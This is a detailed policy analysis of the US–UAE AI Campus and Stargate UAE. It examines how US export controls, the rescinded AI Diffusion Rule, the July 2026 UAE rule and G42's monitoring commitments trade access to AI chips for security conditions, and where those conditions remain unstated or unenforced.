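# The US–UAE AI Campus and Stargate UAE: Trading Chip Access for Security Commitments

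## Background: chip export controls, G42 and what the deals were meant to test

The UAE–US AI Campus is a 5-gigawatt data center site that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi under a May 2025 agreement between the US and UAE governments. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first project on the site, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia chips that OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are to operate. In 2025, shipping such chips to Abu Dhabi required permission from the US government, which offered it in return for commitments about who would hold and use the chips. It is an open question whether a government can enforce such commitments once the chips are in another country.

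### Export licenses and country groups

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of multiplications in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted their sale to China in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said the reason was that China was turning civilian technology to military use. A year later, its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) said more specifically that AI can make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and that it can be used in radar, jamming, signals intelligence and facial-recognition surveillance.

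An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named recipient. The exporter files an application that identifies the item, quantity, buyer and end user, and BIS reviews it under a policy that the regulations set in advance for each kind of destination. Under a "presumption of approval", the application succeeds unless officials find a reason to refuse it. Under a "presumption of denial", it fails unless there is a case for granting it. BIS can attach conditions to a license. The controls still apply after delivery, so a buyer may need permission again to send the chip to another country or transfer it to another firm in the same country. "License exceptions" in the regulations allow some transactions without an application. US law also covers Nvidia's best chips, which are made in Taiwan, because it applies to foreign-made chips that are the direct product of US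 technology or software.

These rules govern physical chips. Renting computing time over a network, called remote access, involves no shipment to the customer, so a license requirement on shipments does not by itself prevent it. BIS knew of this gap by October 2023, when it asked for public comments on the risks of rented computing.

Whether an export needs a license depends largely on the destination's "country groups", which are lettered lists in the export regulations. A country can be in several groups at once. Group A:5 contains close partners. The D groups contain countries that raise specific concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5. Until BIS moved it in July 2026, the UAE was in the fairly favorable group B but also in D:3 and D:4, according to the Federal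 Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

The UAE came under the AI chip controls because of its missile listing. An earlier sign came in August 2023, when Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required licenses for some of its A100 and H100 chips going to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries, according to AGBI, a Gulf business news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, extended the license requirement from China and Macau to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in a favored A group. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* uses the UAE as its example of a newly covered country.

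BIS said it wanted to see the shipments because of reports that countries of concern had used third countries to divert restricted chips or gain access to them. It was not acting on a complaint about Emirati missiles. Applications for the UAE therefore carried a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, which made the requirement fairly permissive on paper.

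### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

US concern about one Emirati buyer, G42, became public in late November 2023, when the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials were pressing the company to cut its ties with China. These included partnerships with the telecommunications company Huawei and the genetics company BGI, and large investments in Chinese firms. Huawei, which is under US sanctions, had supplied G42's technology infrastructure, according to a summary of the story in Fortune (2023). G42 is a holding company founded in 2018, with subsidiaries that apply AI to energy, satellite imagery and health care, according to the Middle East Institute. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, and its investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the US private equity firm Silver Lake.

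G42 quickly gave way, at least in its public statements. In early December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, saying "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023).

This did not satisfy Republican congressman Mike Gallagher. Writing on January 3, 2024 as chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), he asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that exporters may supply only under special restrictions. He alleged that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies supporting the Chinese military, and that US hardware and software in G42's hands were "at significant risk for diversion" to Chinese affiliates. He also warned that Huawei could use advanced computing remotely through G42's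 cloud services. Much of the letter establishes associations through shared executives, joint research and partnerships, but it does not document a diverted chip. SpaceWar reported G42's reply that such partnerships were "standard practice among global technology companies".

A more serious allegation emerged in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had collected information in 2022 suggesting that G42 technology had gone to Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye attributes the account of the Huawei transfer to two unnamed sources. If they are right, the episode is direct evidence of the harm the export controls are meant to prevent. Because it predates G42's promise to leave China, it bears on how far to trust the company but is not evidence that G42 broke that promise.

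### The Microsoft investment of 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Microsoft (2024), a "first-of-its-kind binding agreement" backed the deal and gave assurances to the US and UAE governments. Its formal name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is a little misleading, because Microsoft describes it as an agreement between G42 and Microsoft, which they drew up "in close consultation" with the two governments. The announcement lists the subjects the agreement covers (trade law, security, responsible AI and business integrity) but not its terms.

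This was the first instance of the bargain that the campus repeats on a far larger scale. G42 got capital, a cloud platform and standing in Washington, and in return the US got Huawei out. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the tie-up a "positive development" for that reason, Fortune (2024) reported that June.

It is harder to establish how completely G42 removed its Huawei equipment. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports the removal as fact and says the agreement gave Microsoft audit rights over G42's use of the technology. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, the China ties were gone. These claims come from a news outlet and from officials who favored the arrangement, and outsiders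 cannot check them against an inventory. Microsoft had also just invested $1.5 billion in G42, the company it was auditing.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule, an attempt to turn such one-off arrangements into a system. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the problem behind the rule was that data center builders go where power is cheap and subsidies are generous, and such places are not always reliably aligned with the United States or easy to insulate from Beijing. The UAE fits that description fairly well.

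The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries, along with Macau, faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including the UAE, faced a cap. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country for 2025 to 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translated the cap into 50,000 advanced chips, which works out to 15,800 units per chip, about the rating of an Nvidia H100. BIS would presume approval for exports below the cap and had a policy of denial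 for exports above it.

This limit was tight for the UAE. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, while the first phase of Stargate UAE alone is 200 megawatts.

There were several ways past the cap:

- A government that gave the US formal assurances on export controls and technology security could have its cap doubled, to about 100,000 chips.
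- A company based in the US or one of the 18 allies could become a "universal validated end user". Microsoft, for example, could then have placed up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in the UAE.
- A company from any country outside the embargoed group, G42 included, could apply to be a "national validated end user". Its allowance in a given country would have risen from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.
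- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year for one buyer needed no license and did not count.

Computing power that went to validated companies did not count against the country's cap either, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms. So the UAE could have hosted more than the 50,000 that critics and reporters tended to quote.

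Validated status came with published conditions. A company had to be free of ties to the military and intelligence bodies named in the export rules, and to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking gear from Chinese suppliers. It had to report its chips at each facility twice a year, and a national validated end user also had to list its customers. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to the company's security each year. National applicants had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. No validated company could train the most advanced closed models outside the allied countries without permission. BIS could inspect records and sites and revoke the status of a company that failed to comply.

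Exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and the agency promised a replacement. On the same day, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, on the use of US chips to train or run Chinese models, and on diversion.

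BIS kept enforcing the older license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country wherever they operated. The UAE was still in D:4, so it still needed licenses. In May 2025 the cap on the UAE ended, along with the public list of conditions for exceeding it, and the license terms were now open to negotiation.

### Conditional chip diffusion

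Conditional chip diffusion means letting another country have advanced AI chips in return for commitments on who may hold and use them. The Diffusion Rule included both this approach and the three competing approaches.

| Approach | What decides whether a chip ships | Where the Diffusion Rule used it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | The destination, or the buyer's home country | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
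| Fixed cap | The total computing power already licensed | The UAE and most other countries |
| Conditional diffusion | The buyer's commitments, and whether it keeps them | Validated end users, under ceilings of their own |
| Unrestricted sale | The buyer's money | The 18 allies, apart from a one-time certification |

Under a ban or a cap, the enforcing government has little to do after the sale except watch for smuggling and keep count of the chips. Conditional diffusion is more demanding because someone has to monitor what happens inside a foreign data center for years. But it allows much larger sales and, unlike an unrestricted sale, gives the seller something to bargain with, as Huawei's removal from G42 illustrates. The US cannot easily take back chips it has already shipped, so its leverage comes from being able to refuse further shipments and depends on the buyer still wanting more.

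Defenders and critics of the UAE deals disagree about the answers more than about the questions. Five questions recur.

1. Are the conditions written down and checkable? Helberg's defense of the deals rests on monitoring. He told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system meant to let US officials confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. That is reassuring only if there are definite terms to monitor against. Outsiders may never see them, because a statute generally bars BIS from releasing licensing information unless it finds that release is in the national interest.

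2. Did the US release chips only as the other side met its conditions? FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, argued that the missile report should slow AI exports to the Gulf. TNW tells a more favorable story, in which each concession by G42 bought a permission with an expiry date. Both accounts assume that Washington can pace what it releases.

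3. Have chips or computing time reached unapproved users? This was Gallagher's fear in 2024, and he had both diversion and remote access in mind. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, has dismissed the claim that Gulf chip exports open a route to China.

4. Can the US still withdraw access? The Diffusion Rule had a revocation clause. Under the July 2026 rule that replaced individual licenses for some buyers, G42's access lapses around April 2027 unless it becomes a US company or wins a fresh approval. TNW argues that American ownership would turn a license into something closer to a property right, which would make withdrawal harder.

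5. Did the US get what it was promised? For Chhabra the return was Huawei's exclusion. The UAE has since pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, and Al Zeyoudi says it is ahead of schedule. House Democrats have asked who else benefited, pointing to the purchase of 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency venture by a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. Helberg rejected the implication, saying that the US wanted to export AI chips in any case.

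## What the official texts promise and require

### The May 2025 announcements

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The fullest official account, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centers, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build the campus, and "several US companies" would help operate it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a larger American role, saying that American companies would operate the data centers and sell "American-managed cloud services" throughout the region.

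The security conditions take up very little of the announcement. The UAE committed to "stringent measures" against diversion. The two governments would "enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols", which check the identity of anyone who wants computing time, and they reserved the computing power for US hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google) and "approved cloud service providers". The reservation is the most definite of these conditions, since an inspector could compare it with a list of tenants. But Commerce did not say who approves a cloud provider or by what standard. Because cloud companies rent computing power to others, the condition mostly determines which companies rent out the computing power. Who eventually uses it depends on the know-your-customer checks, and Commerce gave no details of those.

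An agreement between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, underlies the campus. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* sets it out in four short paragraphs. The US will "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the campus, while "meeting robust US security standards". The governments will make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. A working group, due within 30 days, will implement and monitor these commitments. The text contains no chip numbers, audits or penalties. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) uses the same wording.

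Neither government appears to have published a fuller text, though there are good reasons to think one exists. According to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, the White House described commitments that are missing from the four published paragraphs. The UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* again included the matching investment in "the framework", which it said was signed in May 2025. Either the signed document is longer than the published one, or officials have been attributing separate promises to it.

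The matching investment is at least measurable. If the UAE hosts 5 gigawatts of data centers, it must support 5 gigawatts in the United States. But the White House wording sets no deadline, and "invest in, build, or finance" is broad enough that a minority stake in an already planned US data center would arguably count.

OpenAI published *Introducing Stargate UAE* on May 22, a week after the unveiling. The partners are G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, the networking equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. It also announced Emirati investment in Stargate's US sites but gave no amount. Its only statement on security was a general assurance that the project would help allies gain access to AI "responsibly and securely".

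The deal's best-known figure comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. Press reports put G42's share at one fifth. The White House and Commerce statements contained no such quota. If the reports are right, the UAE could import ten times as many chips in one year as the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap had allowed over three years. The difference in computing power would be even larger, because the cap was equivalent to 50,000 of the older H100 chips.

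### The two monitoring arrangements

In practice, the promises about diversion and access depend on two systems at G42. The Regulated Technology Environment is G42's set of security controls for housing US chips. The common operating picture is the monitoring system that Helberg described to Congress.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington gave the strongest official description of the Regulated Technology Environment. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, wrote that Emirati organizations acquiring regulated US technology would face "regular audits, third-party validations, and active oversight by both nations' governments". He did not say who the auditors would be, how often they would visit, or who would read their findings.

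G42 lists the controls: physical and network access restrictions, staff screening, continuous logging, and separation of regulated systems from others. It says they are in line with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls, which is a weaker claim than having passed an assessment against the catalog. The company also described the environment as approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines in a press release about its chip licenses, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

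Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) gives more practical detail. The servers are physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, so an attacker cannot reach them through a poorly protected camera. G42 uses only hardware from Western manufacturers and does not let Chinese nationals work in the data centers. Sensors can also flag a customer whose computing use jumps in a way that suggests it is training a very large model, but G42 itself monitors the readings. These measures look like a sensible defense against thieves and hackers. However, Gallagher's worry in 2024 was about G42's own choice of partners and customers, and on that point the environment relies on G42 to report on itself unless the outside audits are thorough.

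G42's planned common operating picture would fill that gap if it worked as described. In February 2026 the company announced its "intent to develop" the system, which would verify where each chip is, show continuously who is authorized to use it, and cryptographically track the work of G42's clusters at the level of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, so counting them measures a cluster's work. Cryptography can make such a record hard to falsify, but it cannot establish that the customer named in the record is the real one.

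Accounts differ on who would see the data and how. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes Helberg as saying the system "could allow American policymakers to actually have total transparency". Helberg also called it a voluntary pilot. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises real-time visibility to "US partners". G42's announcement mentions "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which sounds more like scheduled meetings than real-time access.

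A US–UAE working group met on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that, in the State Department's statement afterwards, the US reaffirmed the UAE's access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged G42's progress on its "already operational" Regulated Technology Environment. The statement was more cautious than Helberg about the common operating picture. He had told Congress a month earlier that G42 had agreed to build it, while the statement described it as something that "G42 and its U.S. partners are exploring". A company's partners are usually other companies, so the "US partners" in the embassy's description may not be government officials.

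Core42's *Services Agreement*, the standard online terms of G42's cloud arm, also poses a small obstacle. It allows the company to share data about a customer's usage with third parties only in aggregated and anonymous form, though a separate clause permits it to disclose confidential information that a government body requires. The regulated clusters may well run on other terms, but under these ones Core42 could not simply give an American company usage data on individual customers.

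### The July 2026 rule

Until July 10, 2026, exporters needed a license for each of these buyers, and BIS could write security conditions into it. The rule that took effect that day removed that requirement for some of the buyers. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for a US military operation called Epic Fury, its trade and investment, and its commitment to preventing diversion as reasons for the change.

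BIS first moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners. AI chips had needed a license because the UAE was in D:4, so the move alone would have ended the requirement. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name, with one exemption for exports whose "ultimate consignee" (the party that takes delivery) and "all end users" are on a new list of approved entities. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that press coverage overstated the change when it described the hardware as license-free for the UAE.

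BIS amended the regulation to include the requirement only for the less powerful of the controlled chips. It explained in the rule's preamble that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the most powerful ones, according to Baker McKenzie. The preamble relied on a worldwide license requirement, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, that BIS was enforcing only for selected destinations. BIS repealed that worldwide requirement in November 2026. The summary of the repeal, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds five countries with a high risk of diversion to "the current license requirements". Those requirements presumably still cover the UAE, although the summary does not name it.

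The list of approved entities has three classes:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify.
- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The agencies and the US companies can also use a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military items, satellites and data center security equipment. G42 and Core42 get only the chips. The rule sets no limit on quantity for any of the three classes. It also does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or the common operating picture, so G42's approval does not formally depend on keeping either running.

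Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to notify the applicant. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally take part in reviewing export licenses, have no stated role. For the Strategic Trade Authorization, the Federal Register notice bases the decision on a case-by-case assessment of US interests that includes the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". For chips, it sets out the procedure but no separate criteria.

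BIS did not put MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, on the list, but said it "intends to favorably review" license applications for semiconductors and servers involving the company. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that this sentence is outside the regulatory text, so each transaction still needs its own review. BIS did not explain why it singled out MGX, whose dealings with the Trump family's cryptocurrency company were already in dispute.

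G42's and Core42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note from the law firm Skadden by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), gives April 10, which is 270 days after the rule's publication on July 14. In the preamble, BIS says that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April 6 expiry, they must apply to keep their status. The regulation itself is stricter, because the approval lapses automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Becoming US companies would therefore not be enough without action by BIS.

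BIS also left "U.S. companies" undefined, as Morgan Lewis notes. The term, which appears in the only condition with a date, could mean incorporation in Delaware, a headquarters in the United States or majority American ownership. This is a large gap because the effect on who controls G42 could range from almost nothing, if Delaware incorporation is enough, to a great deal, if majority American ownership is required.

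### Three shipments, before and after

Before July 10, 2026, an American manufacturer needed a license to send a rack of Nvidia's GB300 servers to any buyer in Abu Dhabi, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) confirms. Since then, whether the manufacturer needs a license has depended on the recipient.

| Recipient in the UAE | Before the rule | After the rule |
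|---|---|---|
| G42 | License needed | No license until April 6, 2027, if every end user is also approved |
| A state-owned firm | License needed | License still needed, unless BIS adds the firm to the list |
| OpenAI's local subsidiary | License needed | No license and no expiry date, if every end user is also approved |

The Emirati armed forces can receive any number of these servers without a license, while a state-owned water company needs a license for even one rack. The water company would still need one if G42 took delivery on its behalf, because it would still be an end user, and Egan and colleagues stress that every end user must be on the list, "not just the purchaser". The armed forces, the water company and G42 also all remain subject to Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts exports for particular uses and to particular users whatever the destination.

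### Customers who rent the chips

It would be easier for the water company to leave the servers in G42's building and rent time on them. Whether renting makes it an end user matters a great deal, because most of the approved companies rent out computing power.

A cloud customer probably does not count as an end user under the export regulations, which define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. The customer uses the chips remotely and receives nothing. In 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore serve customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

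The campus's purpose also favors this reading. Commerce advertised it as a way for US companies to serve nearly half the world's population, which would be impossible if every customer had to be on a list of eight American companies, two Emirati ones and the UAE government. The opposite reading fits ordinary business usage, and Core42's contract defines "End User" as anyone who directly or indirectly uses its services, but a private contract does not determine what the term means in export law.

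BIS addressed part of the problem in November 2026 with a separate control on remote access. The rule was meant to bring protections for remote use closer to those for physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,800 units each, that is about 760 H100s.

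The control applies to data centers anywhere. It is in Part 744, and a place on the UAE list does not override that part, so G42 is covered. The control also covers changes of use after delivery. If a cluster that began with Emirati customers later took on a large Chinese customer, its operator would need a license. Operators also have to add up the computing power of data centers that work together as one system, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across buildings.

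The control does not cover smaller rentals, so a Chinese company could rent 500 H100s from Core42 without triggering it. BIS also exempted the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies altogether. Unlisted customers from most other countries can rent without limit. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its old position on cloud services. The control's effect will depend largely on whether operators can tell who owns their customers, which the know-your-customer checks of May 2025 were meant to establish.

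### What the texts leave unstated

The AI Diffusion Rule had set out reporting, assessment and inspection duties for companies in G42's position, but the July 2026 rule has no equivalent for the companies on its list. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and ordinary export law still punishes violations such as an unlicensed transfer to an unapproved firm. But G42 would not break any published rule by abandoning the common operating picture, and the published texts set no penalty if the UAE's matching investment falls short.

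BIS also did not specify what would lead it to remove a company from the approved list. A diverted chip, a failed audit or a concealed Chinese customer might be grounds for removal, and so might something unrelated to chips. This gives Washington flexibility, and BIS could remove G42 quickly because it can amend the list without advance notice or public comment, just as it created the list. But G42 cannot know exactly what it must avoid, and outsiders cannot tell whether BIS is overlooking a breach.

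Some of the missing terms may be in the unpublished agreement or in the confidential licenses that BIS issued before July 2026. Chips that reach G42 under the new exemption don't need individual licenses, so BIS cannot use such licenses to set those terms. If the approval lapses in April 2027, exporters will again need licenses for new shipments, but the rule does not require G42 to return or switch off the chips it already has.

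## What has been licensed, shipped and built

### From the unveiling to the first approvals

After the unveiling in May 2025, G42 waited six months for the Commerce Department to approve any chips, although press reports had put its share of the UAE's quota at one fifth. Neither government appears to have explained the delay publicly, so the explanations come from the press. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials had discussed cutting off G42's direct access to AI chips, and that Commerce did not then plan to approve Nvidia sales to the company but might later. A reader quoted the story in a comment under IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).

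G42 was also short of tenants. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025), citing one unnamed person, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were negotiating for computing capacity at the campus in early September, but none had signed. The same person said G42 was considering chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American companies, so switching to them would not have freed G42 from US export controls.

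In October the US approved chip exports worth billions of dollars for American companies in the UAE, including Oracle, but not for G42. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that the approval came after the UAE agreed to make reciprocal investments of an unspecified amount in the United States. The licenses presumably had security terms too, but the investment agreement was the only precondition the press reported.

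Semafor gave two explanations for G42's exclusion. One was that the UAE had to work harder to reassure China hawks in Washington once the Biden-era rules were gone. The other, from the risk analyst Rachel Ziemba, was "bandwidth issues" in the administration, meaning officials were too busy. The first would mean that officials were withholding chips until they felt secure, which is how conditional chip diffusion is supposed to work, whereas a delay caused by busy officials is not evidence about the conditions. Semafor also reported that G42's security already met industry standards, which left the company few improvements to offer. It is therefore hard to see what new security condition G42 could have met before Commerce approved its chips the following month.

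### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft had received its own licenses in September 2025, and its account of them is the most precise public record of AI chips in the UAE. Under Biden-era licenses, Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. The September licenses allowed it to add GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

*Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported this as "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", which was probably too high by a factor of about ten. An A100 has a total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules, of about 5,000. A GB300 processor has about 61,000, based on the full-rack speed in TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*. If Microsoft converted on a similar basis, its new licenses covered roughly 5,000 GB300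 processors.

Microsoft attributes the earlier licenses largely to its "substantial work" to meet their cybersecurity and national security conditions, and says the September licenses were based on updated safeguards. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the conditions as "very strict". This is the strongest evidence in the sequence that a condition was met before a release, but it depends on Microsoft's word, since neither the company nor BIS has published the conditions.

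### The November 2025 approval

G42 received approval in November 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance.

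So Commerce announced the approval before the two companies had met the requirements, and possibly before BIS had finalized them. This was not necessarily lax, because BIS could have held up shipments until it was satisfied, and about six months passed before the UAE announced a delivery. But there is no public record of BIS checking anything in that time.

In a November press release carried by AAP, G42 described the licensing as building on "a common operating picture" developed with the United States. Three months later, G42 announced only that it intended to develop a system of that name. The earlier phrase probably meant a shared understanding between the two governments, and it should not count as evidence that the monitoring system already existed.

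The 35,000 processors approved in November, at 61,000 units each, have a total processing performance of about 2.1 billion units. That is 2.7 times the basic cap that the AI Diffusion Rule had set for the whole country over three years. In May 2025, Bloomberg had reported, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that G42 might eventually buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. The November approval covered roughly a tenth of that computing power.

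### How far 35,000 chips go

Two estimates from May 2025 imply that each chip needs about 2 kilowatts of power. In *UAE chip deal*, Combs reported that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had calculated that the 5-gigawatt campus would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a GB300 server with 72 chips uses about 140 kilowatts. Reuters, in a story carried by Gulf Today, used that figure to calculate that the 200-megawatt first phase would support about 100,000 chips.

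At this rate, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, a third of the first phase. Yet Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 now had the chips it needed to deliver the first phase. Part of the discrepancy may come from ambiguity over what counts as one GB300. Strictly, the name refers to a "superchip" that joins one general-purpose processor to two AI processors (GPUs). A full rack holds 36 superchips and therefore 72 GPUs. Nvidia also mounts four GPUs on a single board, according to Lockwood, so a third way of counting, by board, is possible but less likely.

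| Meaning of "one GB300" | GPUs in 35,000 | Power needed | Share of the first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 35,000 | 70 MW | 35% |
| One superchip | 70,000 | 140 MW | 70% |
| One four-GPU board | 140,000 | 280 MW | 140% |

Commerce wrote of "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". "Blackwell chips" suggests single GPUs, as most press coverage assumes, but "GB300s" suggests superchips that contain two GPUs each. An inspector who did not know which unit the license used could not tell whether G42 had received its full allowance or twice as much.

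By the same arithmetic, the UAE would need to finish a gigawatt of new data centers every year to house its reported national quota of 500,000 chips a year. It had 200 megawatts visibly under construction in late 2025, so buildings and power, more than the quota, would have limited the number of chips it could use.

### Deliveries in 2026

Semafor (2026) reported from Davos that G42 said in January 2026 it expected its advanced chips and the first phase of Stargate UAE within months. On May 8 Ambassador Al Otaiba announced that the first shipment had arrived. Ata reports in *Al Otaiba* that more deliveries would follow in the coming months. The South China Morning Post identified the chips as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300. Neither government appears to have published how many chips arrived or which company received them.

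The US had acknowledged six weeks earlier that G42's Regulated Technology Environment was running, Bloomberg Government reported, so the order of events is at least consistent with a condition being met before the chips were released. But G42 was still only exploring the common operating picture, so the chips arrived before that monitoring system was in place. The National (2026) described Emirati assurances against misuse as vital to the US decision, but these were promises about future conduct that BIS could test only once the chips were there.

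Since July 2026, G42 and the other approved entities have been able to import chips without individual licenses (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). A license approval, such as the one in November 2025, gives outsiders an upper limit on what a company can receive. They no longer have such a limit for G42, and the public record of deliveries depends on what the companies and governments choose to announce.

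### Construction of the first phase

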